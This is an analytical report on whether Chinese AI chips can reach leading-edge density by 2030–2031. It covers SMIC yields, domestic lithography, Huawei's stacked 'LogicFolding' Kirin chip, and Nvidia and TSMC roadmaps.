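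China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July, with the aim of limited commercial deployment, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). An earlier Chinese immersion machine, announced in 2023 for 28 nm chips, never went into use, according to Live Trading News' *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Domestic DUV machines would protect SMIC against tighter export controls, but they wouldn't by themselves make its chips denser.

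### How many of the chips work

Each additional patterning step can lower the yield. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer and that a single defect ruins a die:

Y = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, assuming a yield of 70%. The formula then gives a density of 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the yield would be about 35% for a 400 mm² die like those in the Ascend 950, 18% for a 665 mm² die like those in the Ascend 910C, and 12% for an 800 mm² die.

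This goes some way towards explaining why outside estimates of SMIC's yield disagree. The most recent is 26% for SMIC's 7 nm production, against 90% at TSMC, which Live Trading News attributes to a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article doesn't give the size of the chip, and the meaning of the figure depends heavily on it:

| Die to which the 26% applies | Defects per cm² | Yield at 137 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² |
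|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 0.98 | 26% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 0.34 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 0.20 | 76% | 44% | 26% |

The 26% yield probably refers to a large AI die. If it were the yield for phone chips, almost none of SMIC's Ascend dies would work, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's plans to ship hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s this year. If the CNAS figures for SMIC and TSMC refer to dies of equal size, SMIC has about 13 times as many defects per unit of area as TSMC. The ratio would be lower if TSMC's 90% came from a smaller chip.

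Estimates also differ in what they count as a working chip. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from another Washington think tank, cited a source who said that about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on a wafer were fully functional, a yield of about 20%. SemiWiki quotes the report as saying that an unknown share of the other dies worked with reduced performance. AI chips contain many identical cores, so a maker can switch off the faulty ones and still sell the chip. CSIS's source said there was little demand for such chips from Huawei.

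A Korean report that four out of five Ascend 910Bs were "defective" has the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that some translations described the chips as unusable, while others said only that they had defects. It doubted that the total yield was as low as 20%, because production would then make no financial sense. This objection is weak because Huawei can't buy the chips elsewhere and has state support.

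Sam Wang estimates yields for three Huawei chips, from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. The estimates fall from 46% for the smallest chip to 25% for the largest on a 7 nm-class process, and from 36% to 15% on a 5 nm-class one. The simple formula predicts a much steeper drop. If the smallest and largest chips are about the size of the Kirin 9020 and an Ascend 910C die, a 46% yield for the smallest would mean only about 2% for the largest. Wang may have counted partly working chips or assumed that defects occur in clusters, which spares more of the large dies. A forum post by huemens in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a weaker source, repeats a press report that Morgan Stanley puts the yield of SMIC's AI chips at around 30%.

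If Wang is right, a denser process could reduce the number of working AI chips that SMIC gets from each wafer. N+4 would fit about 22% more copies of the same design on a wafer, but if yield fell from 25% to 15%, the number of working chips would still fall by about 27%. SMIC can make up for this with more wafers. Patel and colleagues expected its capacity for 7 nm and denser chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

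Huawei can also raise yields by using smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, with much smaller dies than its predecessor's. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would double the share of dies that work. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), by contrast, argued in March that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for data-centre AI chips. By May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) was discussing smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to compensate for its older processes.

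### A Chinese EUV machine

With EUV, SMIC could print many of its finest layers in a single exposure. EUV machines are very hard to build because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass lenses, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely precise mirrors. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs's summary of the report, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025, using some parts from older ASML machines. It fills almost an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and its Chinese optics were still less accurate than the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.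 The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Reports since then describe progress on components, but none describes a complete machine in production. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the iXBT article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years (late 2029 to late 2031). The company says 90% of the components are Chinese.

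*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source still performs far below what commercial production requires. Experts told Jo they doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that a South Korean company had also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this meant little for commercial production. He suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the US and its allies that export controls are futile.

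ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines didn't go on sale until 2019, about 18 years later. China could be faster, because it knows which design works and can study parts and hire former engineers from ASML. If China took half as long, counting from early 2025, chips made with its machines would go on sale in early 2034.

The official 2028 target is also only for making working chips on a prototype. A production machine has to print wafers quickly and run reliably for months. Gerald Yin, who heads the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, says that even new systems from the world's largest suppliers typically need two to three years of tuning when leading factories first install them. At that pace, a Chinese EUV machine ready to install in 2028 would reach full production in 2030 or 2031, and one ready in 2030 would reach it in 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI expects domestic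 EUV machines only after 2030, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang is more optimistic about China's chipmaking equipment.

### The likely density in 2030

Without EUV, a Chinese AI chip sold in 2030 will most likely have a planar density of about 138 MTr/mm² on the Bohr formula, which is the projected density of SMIC's N+4 process. TSMC offered the same density with N5 in 2020. A density of 164 MTr/mm² is possible if N+5 arrives by late 2029, but SMIC would have to introduce two increasingly difficult processes without slowing down. TrendForce analyst Joanne Chiang likewise told Electronics360 that she expects steady improvement over the next five years rather than a sudden leap to the most advanced processes.

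Chinese-made EUV machines would probably not change this range by 2030. Even if a few were ready early, SMIC would gain most at first by using them to replace quadruple patterning in its most difficult layers, which would save steps and could raise yield. EUV doesn't guarantee high density either, since TSMC's N6 uses it and is less dense than SMIC's N+3. In an extremely favourable case, SMIC might match the 215 MTr/mm² of TSMC's N3E, but it would need a mature EUV machine and a new process that uses it within four years.

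TSMC's A14 has an estimated density of 283–290 MTr/mm², so a single layer of SMIC logic in 2030 would be about half to three-fifths as dense. Huawei's 2031 target is 292–295 on the same scale. Two complete layers of N+4 would reach 276, slightly below that target, and two of N+5 would reach 327.

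## Stacking layers of logic to reach 1.4 nm-equivalent density

In 2030, a single layer of SMIC logic will probably be only about half as dense as TSMC's A14, so Huawei's target depends on stacking layers with LogicFolding. Chipmakers already stack silicon, usually by putting a complete part of the chip, such as a cache, on its own die. According to Caixin (2026), Nvidia and TSMC responded to Huawei's announcement by pointing out that the industry had used 3D stacking for a decade. TechInsights' *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis* found hybrid bonding, the copper-to-copper joint that Huawei relies on, in an Apple laptop chip. Huawei goes further by dividing individual circuits between layers, so a signal can cross between them in the middle of a calculation.

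### How folding shortens the wires

A chip's flip-flops hold data between the pulses of its clock. After each pulse, the data travel through gates and wires to the next flip-flops and have to arrive before the next pulse. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, limits the clock speed. Much of its delay comes from the wires. A wire's delay is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt), and both increase with length:

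delay ∝ resistance × capacitance ∝ length²

A wire's delay grows roughly with the square of its length, so making it 30% shorter roughly halves the delay (0.7² = 0.49). Designers can also break up a long wire with buffers, small circuits that amplify the signal, but these take up space and use power. LogicFolding stacks gates that would otherwise be far apart, so a short vertical connection replaces the long wire and the circuit needs fewer buffers. For one folded processor core, He Tingbo reports about 30% less wire and less than half as many buffers in the network that distributes the clock signal.

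The manufacturing process is roughly as follows:

1. The foundry makes the two parts of the circuit on separate wafers and finishes each with a very flat surface of insulator and copper pads.
2. A bonding machine turns one wafer over and aligns its pads with those of the other. He Tingbo gives the required accuracy (overlay) as better than 0.5 μm.
3. The machine presses the wafers together. The insulating surfaces stick, and heat makes the copper pads expand and fuse.
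4. The manufacturer thins one wafer and connects the circuits to the outside through copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias.
5. It cuts the bonded wafers into individual stacks.

The pads have to be close together, or signals must detour sideways to reach them, which reduces the benefit of stacking. He Tingbo recommends a pad spacing less than about three times the spacing of the chip's topmost wires, which is 720 nm. The pads in Huawei's first folded chip are 1.5 μm apart, or 2.1 times the wire spacing. Test chips for 2027 have reached 1 μm, and Huawei plans to reach 720 nm within three years, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026).

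Photographs of the chip support Huawei's claim of more than 50 million connections. The Chinese news site IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* reports that the analysis firm Kurnal Insights found two dies of 11.13 × 10.84 mm. A full grid of pads 1.5 μm apart would fit about 54 million connections on that area. Only about a tenth of the connections, more than 5 million, carry signals, according to Xu Songyu, a manager in Huawei's phone chip business, in HK01's *華為韜定律破解摩爾定律極限！拆解麒麟9050摺疊晶片黑科技*.

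### The first folded phone chip

He Tingbo reports a rise in footprint density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm² and a 41% gain in power efficiency. She also reports that the main processor core of the Kirin 9050 Pro (Kirin 2026 in her papers) has a maximum clock speed of 3.1 GHz, about 13% above its predecessor's 2.75 GHz.

The new chip doesn't achieve its efficiency and clock speed gains at the same time. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the 41% efficiency gain with the new chip running at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 V, against 2.75 GHz and 1.1 V for the old one. The 13% gain in clock speed requires 1.1 V. The May version of Huawei's paper describes a 41% "power-efficiency gain", which would normally mean 41% more work per watt, but the English abstract of He Tingbo's July revision gives 41% less power for the same performance, which is 69% more work per watt.

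Most of this saving comes from the lower voltage. Ignoring leakage current, a circuit's energy use is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage, so going from 1.1 V to 0.9 V cuts the energy for the same work by 33%. Everything else, including the shorter wires, cuts the remainder by only about 12%. Folding helps make the lower voltage possible because signals have less distance to cover and can still arrive on time. The lower clock speed also helps, and the new core makes up for it by doing about 10% more work per clock cycle. Some of that gain may come from design changes unrelated to folding.

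The Geekerwan teardown confirms that Huawei divides the main parts of the chip between the dies. According to Bùi, the upper die holds most of the units that carry out instructions in the fastest processor core, and the caches sit directly beneath the units that load and store data. IT之家 describes one die as mainly logic and the other as mainly memory. The Kirin therefore shows that Huawei can mass-produce logic on top of cache. It is weaker evidence that Huawei can stack two full layers of logic, which an AI chip would need to double its arithmetic units within the same footprint.

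The higher footprint density also requires more silicon. Each die measures about 121 mm², so the two together have 72% more area than the previous Kirin, which SemiAnalysis puts at roughly 140 mm². Averaged over both layers, the density is 119 MTr/mm², 23% below the previous Kirin's 155.

The conflicting figure of 28% for the density gain also appears in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's launch report, *„Хуауей“ представи серията смартфони Mate 90 с нови чипове Kirin*. Combined with Huawei's 238 MTr/mm², which the report also gives, a 28% gain would put the previous chip at 186 MTr/mm². The teardown of that chip supports 155 MTr/mm² instead, so 28% is probably a mistake or refers to something else, such as the increase in the total number of transistors, which would be about 32% if density and footprint changed as stated.

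Independent tests show a clear improvement, but none directly checks the 41% or the 13%. In Geekerwan's test, the Mate 90 Pro Max, which has the folded chip, ran the game Genshin Impact at 60 frames per second while drawing 4.2 W, close to the efficiency of an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to HK01's *華為麒麟9050 Pro超預期？*. The folded chip also beat Google's Tensor G6, which TSMC makes on N3P, in multi-core processor performance and graphics efficiency. Comparisons between phones are approximate because they depend on the game's resolution and settings. In another game, the Huawei phone supported only a low resolution of 648p.

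Battery life suggests a smaller saving in everyday use. The phone lasted 9 hours 56 minutes in Geekerwan's test, 1 hour 42 minutes longer than its predecessor, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026). But its battery is also 13% larger, so average power fell by only about 6%. The screen, radio and other components also use power, so this doesn't contradict Huawei's figures for individual parts of the chip.

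Huawei's launch figures also make it hard to isolate the effect of folding. Huawei claimed a 31% gain in overall performance for the Mate 90 Pro Max and 27% for the standard Mate 90, whose chip isn't folded, but each phone is compared with its predecessor, so the two gains have different baselines. According to IT之家, the research firm Bernstein thinks the new chip narrowed Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three.

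### From 238 to 400

Huawei's targets for footprint density rise slowly to 292 MTr/mm² in 2030 and then jump to 400 in 2031. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the years up to 2030 folding more of each chip. Two full layers of N+3 logic, at 155 each, could hold at most 310, which is enough for the 2030 target but not for 400. If SMIC's next process, N+4, is 20% denser, two full layers would reach 372, still short of 400.

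The table shows how full the layers would have to be to reach each target. Its figures use He Tingbo's density formula, and the N+5 figures are based on Ahmad and Wagner's projected dimensions.

| Stack | Maximum footprint density (MTr/mm²) | Share of maximum needed for 292 | Share of maximum needed for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of N+3 | 310 | 94% | Not possible |
| Two layers of N+4 | 372 | 78% | Not possible |
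| Two layers of N+5 | 444 | 66% | 90% |
| Three layers of N+3 | 465 | 63% | 86% |
| Three layers of N+4 | 558 | 52% | 72% |

The Kirin 9050 Pro reaches about 85% of the maximum for its two processes (238 out of 281). At the same share, two layers of N+5 would reach 377 and three layers of N+3 would reach 395, both slightly short of the target. Three layers of N+4 would reach 474, comfortably above the target.

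Both routes to 400 are difficult. N+5 might not arrive until late 2031, too late for a phone released that year. A third layer would require a middle die with connections on both faces and vias all the way through it. Each additional bond would also heat the layers already in place. He Tingbo expects bonding at lower temperatures to ease this problem. She also plans to end the vias at the sixth wiring layer instead of the top one, which would free more than 30% of the space for upper-level wiring. Epoch AI describes the 2031 target in one passage as two layers of 5 nm-class logic and in another as requiring three or more layers, and both are consistent with the arithmetic.

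The date is less firm than Huawei's announcement suggests. He Tingbo's May paper gives 2031 in its conclusion but a period ending in 2035 elsewhere, and the July revision still includes that period, according to TrendForce.

The density path is also for Kirin phone chips, and He Tingbo gives no separate path for Ascend AI chips. Ascend chips will use side-by-side dies and coarser stacking until folding reaches them with the Ascend 990 around 2030. If the Ascend 990 matched the Kirin of its year, its footprint density would be 292, not 400. It could be lower, because Huawei folded only selected parts of its first Kirin and may be equally cautious with its first folded Ascend.

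### Why an AI chip is harder to fold

Yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because their dies are larger, and stacking widens the difference. When a manufacturer bonds two whole wafers, it can't match good dies with good dies, so a pair works only if both dies happen to be good. In Epoch AI's example, where 70% of single Kirin dies and 12% of single 800 mm² dies work, about half of the Kirin pairs would work (0.7² = 0.49), compared with 1–2% of the larger pairs. Any faults in the bonding would lower these yields further.

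Huawei can limit this yield loss by using smaller dies. At the same defect density, about 12% of stacked pairs of 400 mm² dies, the size used in the Ascend 950, would work. A flat 800 mm² die would have the same yield, because yield in this simple model depends only on the total area of silicon. Huawei could therefore split a 400 mm² circuit into two stacked 200 mm² layers and keep the 35% yield of the flat version. Each wafer would produce no more working transistors, but they would take up half the footprint, leaving room for more stacks in the package.

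Testing the dies before bonding would also help. If 35% of the dies in each layer worked, bonding only good dies would produce almost three times as many working stacks as bonding whole wafers. But Huawei bonds whole wafers, and to bond only good dies it would have to cut up at least one of the wafers and align its dies one at a time.

Huawei addresses the yield problem with redundancy, meaning spare connections and circuits that can replace faulty ones. He Tingbo gives a yield of about 100% with redundancy, a via failure rate below 100 per million, and a repair rate of 99.9%. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vias in the Kirin. At the maximum failure rate, an average chip would have 8 faulty vias before repairs, but more than 99% of chips would have none afterward. A yield of about 100% is therefore plausible for the connections. The figure probably excludes defects in the dies, which spare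 vias can't reduce to almost zero.

Makers of AI chips can also switch off faulty cores and use the rest of the chip. Folding makes this less effective if each core spans both layers, since a fault in either half disables the whole core. If 10% of the half-cores in each layer were faulty, 19% of the cores would be unusable.

There is little outside evidence on the Kirin's yield. An analyst cited by IT之家 expects each of the Kirin's dies to have a higher yield than the previous chip's larger die. But because Huawei uses the Kirin only in its most expensive phones, the analyst also suspects that few of the finished stacks work. According to Caixin, problems with yield and heat doomed Lakefield, an earlier stacked chip from Intel.

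Heat is a problem for any stack because two layers produce heat in the same footprint, and one layer's heat has to pass through the other. Phone chips are relatively easy to cool. Epoch AI estimates that they draw perhaps 10 W, which is about 8 W per square centimetre for a chip the size of the new Kirin. An AI chip that drew 500 W from two 400 mm² dies would give off about 63 W per square centimetre even without folding.

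He Tingbo's September paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, responds to this objection with measurements from the Kirin. At the same speed as its predecessor, the chip's AI block used 66% less power and gave off 73% less heat per square millimetre, according to TrendForce. The graphics processor used 58% less power. She argues that power fell because moving data accounts for more than 80% of the energy such a block uses, and folding shortens the distance. Typical wire routes in a core became 20% shorter, and some critical paths up to 70% shorter.

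Shorter wires seem to explain only part of the power saving in Huawei's AI block. The block ran at a 63% lower clock speed and at 0.55 V instead of 0.85 V. At that speed, it would need about 2.7 times as many arithmetic units to do the same work, assuming each does the same work per cycle. The lower voltage alone would cut the energy by 58%, leaving a further cut of about 19% for shorter wires and other improvements. Huawei therefore saved power largely by adding silicon and running it slowly. It could do the same with a folded Ascend, but would give up much of the extra speed the additional transistors could provide.

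At full speed, a folded chip can run hotter than a flat one. TechSoda reports that the new Kirin's core has 62.5% of the area of its predecessor's. If the core's energy use scales with the square of its voltage, it would produce about 75% more heat per square millimetre at 1.1 V and 3.1 GHz than the old core did at 2.75 GHz.

Supplying power becomes harder too. Current for the Kirin's upper die has to pass through the lower one, and an AI chip needs several times as much current per square millimetre. Carrying it would require more vias, which take up space that could hold transistors. He Tingbo's paper gives a maximum via spacing of 6 μm. At that spacing, the Kirin's 80,000 vias would take up only about 2.4% of the lower die. Geekerwan's teardown puts the figure at 8% of the usable area, so the vias in the phone probably take up more room than the paper suggests. For later AI chips, Huawei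 plans to bring power in from the back and build voltage regulators into the package.

Folding logic also makes it harder to supply the chip with data. In current AI chips, memory connections run along the edges of the logic die. Doubling each side of the die quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for connections. A second layer of logic adds arithmetic capacity without adding any edge. He Tingbo's long-term solution is to bond memory above or below the logic, where connections can cover the whole surface.

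Design software is another obstacle. Existing tools mostly handle each die separately, but a folded circuit needs software that can place any cell in either layer and check the timing of signals that cross between layers. The two wafers may also come from different batches or different processes, so their transistor speeds can vary more than they would on a single wafer. A signal that arrives on time in one stack may arrive too early or too late in another. He Tingbo reports that Huawei's own preliminary tools give useful results, and calls better software the most important investment for the next decade. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* also lists design software as a challenge, along with cost and heat.

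Huawei can use its phone chips to work on these problems for several years before the Ascend 990. Xu Songyu said in October that the Kirin for 2027 was ready and that all its test results so far had met expectations. TrendForce relays a less optimistic assessment that bonding pitch, wafer warping, alignment and design software need another three to five years of work. If that work takes three years from September 2026, there would be time to apply the results to a chip released in 2030, but if it takes five, there would not.

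### Which bonding tools China can buy or make

China has much better access to bonding equipment than to lithography. Epoch AI lists the following tools and suppliers:

| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research's tools only |
| Filling vias with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
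| Thinning wafers | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding individual dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Huawei depends most on the machines that bond whole wafers, which the Austrian company EV Group can still sell to China. Epoch AI lists the machines that bond individual dies as uncontrolled, but B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University, told TechSoda that the US, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them. He believes this is why Huawei chose to bond whole wafers. If Yang is right, the controls also make it harder for Huawei to raise its yield by testing dies before bonding them.

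Sales figures from Besi, a Dutch maker of die-bonding machines, suggest that China can still buy at least some of the company's products. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI. The figures don't show how much of this was hybrid-bonding equipment.

China also has experience with hybrid bonding and its own equipment suppliers. The memory maker YMTC already uses it in mass production, although memory runs cooler and tolerates defects better than logic. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a hybrid-bonding machine in March 2026, and Hwatsing makes the polishing machines that prepare wafers for bonding. According to Yang, tools from Naura and another Chinese company, Piotech, can achieve the 1.5 μm pitch of the new Kirin. He doesn't say whether they can do so at the yield large AI dies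 would need.

The controls on via equipment could matter more as Huawei adds layers. The Kirin shows that Huawei's manufacturers can already make vias for a two-layer phone chip. A three-layer AI chip would need vias through two of its dies, and it would need many more vias to carry the current.

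## The US chips that would have to be matched

Nvidia plans to ship AI chips with stacked logic in 2028, about two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend and with denser layers than Huawei's. Nvidia's roadmap runs from Rubin, which it already sells, through Rubin Ultra to Feynman. Only Rubin has full published specifications. The evidence on the other two comes from company plans, press reports and outside estimates.

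| | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, original plan | Rubin Ultra, later reports | Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Shipped | Announced | Reported | Announced, but most details only reported |
| First shipments | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 or 2028 | 2028, possibly 2029–2030 |
| Process | TSMC N3P | Probably N3P | Probably N3P | TSMC A16 (reported) |
| Logic dies | 2, side by side | 4, side by side | 2, side by side | Stacked, number unknown |
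| Dense FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | 35 | About 70, if each die equals Rubin's | 38 (Epoch AI's estimate, range about 35–70) | Not published |
| Dense FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | 17.5 | About 35 | About 19 | Not published |
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM4 | 1 TB of HBM4E | 192 or 256 GB in tests | Custom HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | Not compared here | 31 (Epoch AI's estimate, range 22–41) | Not published |
| Power per package | 2.5 kW, including its share of the site | 4.2 kW, including its share of the rack | Not published | Not published |

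### Rubin

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its 72-chip Rubin rack had shipped. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

Nvidia's specification table lists two FP4 speeds for Rubin, 50 petaFLOP/s sparse and 35 dense. Other chips' dense speeds should be compared with the 35. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at FP4 by the dense figure and 25 times as fast by the sparse one. Nvidia's technical description links the sparse speed to "adaptive compression", a hardware feature for running models, so the speed-up probably depends on the data. Rubin's dense speeds are 17.5 petaFLOP/s at FP8 and 4 petaFLOP/s at BF16.

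In early September, Nvidia lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, as TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported. It also cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between its chips, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes the NVLink cut to poor signal quality at the planned frequency. Nvidia published the new figures just before production shipments, so they probably describe the chips customers receive. The lowered memory bandwidth is still almost 50% above Nvidia's original target of 13 TB/s from March 2025.

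Nvidia's table doesn't list the power of a single Rubin package, but it lists 40,000 packages for a 100 MW data centre, or 2.5 kW each. That figure includes a share of the power used by the site's other equipment, so the package itself draws less.

### Rubin Ultra

At its GTC conference in March 2026, Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, the successor to Rubin's HBM4 memory. The chip was due in 2027, in a new rack called Kyber that holds 144 packages. Nvidia had said in 2025 that the rack would need about 600 kW, or about 4.2 kW per package.

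*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report in June that Nvidia had gone back from four dies to two because it doubted that it could manufacture the larger package reliably. A week later, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International) attributes the delay to a large circuit board in the middle of the rack that is hard to manufacture. Nvidia also dropped a stopgap that joined two existing racks, after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout. Nvidia could avoid delaying Rubin Ultra by selling it in current racks, but *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) points out that this would leave the company without a proven way to link more of the chips together.

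Nvidia has also tested versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 GB of memory, less than the current Rubin, and with HBM4 instead of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* attributes this to the HBM shortage. The three main suppliers have reportedly sold all they can make through 2027, and the head of SK Hynix expects shortages until 2030.

Nvidia responded to the report about the rack by saying its "roadmap is intact", but did not confirm or deny the delay. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the roadmap was on track. Neither statement directly contradicts the reports, because a two-die Rubin Ultra that shipped in 2027 would still fit the roadmap's dates.

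Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to be one to two times as fast as Rubin at FP4, with a central estimate of 38 petaFLOP/s, only 9% more than Rubin. The range is wide because Nvidia may still release a four-die package. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Rubin HPC, a version of Rubin for scientific computing, would come out in 2028. It has more than 50,000 CUDA cores, Nvidia's basic processing units, compared with Rubin's 28,672. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* says this suggests four dies.

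These changes also affect older forecasts. The Council on Foreign Relations used Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap to calculate that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027.

### Feynman

Nvidia has confirmed little about its Feynman GPU beyond its 2028 date, stacked dies and custom HBM, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*. In custom HBM, the bottom die of each memory stack takes over some of the memory control from the compute die. Nvidia claims this gives 30% more bandwidth than HBM4E and frees 25% more of the compute die's area.

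凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a Chinese press report based on supply-chain sources, predicts that Feynman will arrive in the second half of 2028. It expects the chip to use TSMC's A16 process and make much more use of SoIC, TSMC's technology for bonding dies on top of each other. TSMC reportedly plans to raise its SoIC capacity from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 50,000 at the end of 2027, partly to supply Nvidia.

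聯合新聞網's earlier *AI晶片Feynman將於輝達GTC大會亮相 全球首款採用台積電1.6奈米製程*, citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, says production of Feynman will start in 2028 but shipments to customers may slip to 2029 or 2030, depending on Nvidia's strategy. The Chinese report is six months newer and says Nvidia is moving staff and suppliers to Feynman early. Both rely on unnamed industry sources. Nvidia's trouble with Rubin Ultra is a reason to take the later dates seriously.

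Epoch AI estimates that Feynman's footprint density will exceed 500 MTr/mm², based on two layers of logic. It assumes that both layers use A16, but notes that Nvidia could combine two processes, as AMD does in the MI450X. TSMC has said that A16 will be up to 10% denser than its 2 nm process, which would give at most about 260 MTr/mm² per layer, or 519 for two. With N3P in the lower layer, the total would be about 484. In either case, Feynman would be at least 60% denser than Huawei's 2031 target of 292–295 on the same scale, and would arrive about three years earlier.

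Two layers may not double the arithmetic, because Nvidia could use the lower one mainly for cache and connections, as AMD did in the MI350X.

Intel may make part of Feynman. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored to outsource to Intel in 2028* relays a report that Intel would make some of the input/output dies and do about a quarter of the packaging, while TSMC kept the main logic dies. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, July 2026) reported that Intel was about to win such a deal. If TSMC keeps the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, Intel's work won't change their transistor density.

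### TSMC's schedule

| Process | Start of production | Density | Speed or power | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Second half of 2026 or 2027 | Up to 10% above N2P, an improved N2 | 8–10% faster, or 15–20% less power | Back |
| A14 | 2028 or 2029 | 20–23% above N2 | Up to 15% faster, or up to 30% less power | Front |
| A14 with backside power | 2029, according to TSMC's 2025 plan | Not stated | Not stated | Back |

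The gains are TSMC's own claims. A designer can't get the full increase in speed and the full saving in power at the same time.

Sources give different dates for both processes. 聯合新聞網 expected A16 production to start in the second half of 2026, while Epoch AI puts A16's introduction of backside power in 2027. For A14, press accounts give 2028 and Epoch AI gives "by 2029". The A14 dates may be compatible. Wafers spend months in the factory and then go through packaging, so a process that starts production late in 2028 would deliver most of its first chips in 2029.

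AI chips usually come later still. TSMC's N5 process went into Apple's phones in 2020, but Nvidia's H100, made with a version of it, shipped in 2022. N3P entered production in late 2024, about two years before Rubin, which uses it, shipped. Defects in a new process ruin a larger share of large AI dies than of small phone chips, and makers of AI chips also have to get packaging and memory ready. After a similar delay, the first AI chips made with A14 would arrive in 2030 or 2031.

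A16 may be an exception. 聯合新聞網 reports that Nvidia will be its first customer and probably the only one initially. The likely reason is that backside power, the main change in A16, suits large, power-hungry chips better than phone chips.

### Backside power delivery

In a conventional chip, all the wiring sits on top of the transistors. Power enters at the top and passes down through more than ten layers of increasingly fine wire. To supply power from the back, the foundry does roughly the following:

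1. It makes the transistors and the signal wiring on the front of the wafer as usual.
2. It bonds the front to a second wafer, which acts as a support, and turns the pair over.
3. It thins the original wafer until only a very thin layer of silicon remains behind the transistors.
4. It makes contacts to the transistors from behind and adds thick power wires.

The thick wires have less resistance, which matters because AI chips draw very large currents. A chip that draws 1,000 W at 0.8 V needs 1,250 amperes. At that current, each 10 millionths of an ohm in the supply wiring lowers the voltage by 0.0125 V and turns about 16 W into heat. Lower resistance lets the chip run faster or at a lower supply voltage. The design also leaves the front free for signals, as Intel's 18A does, and this produces the gain in density.

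The method adds costly steps and makes cooling harder, because thinned silicon spreads heat less well. Nvidia might stay with A16 after A14 becomes available, partly because the first version of A14, though denser, still supplies power from the front.

### Larger packages

Nvidia can also put more silicon in each package. Package size is usually given in reticles, where one reticle is the maximum size of a single die, about 850 mm². According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 reticles (about 4,700 mm²) in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028 (about 11,900 mm², or a square about 11 cm on each side). Logic and memory share this area.

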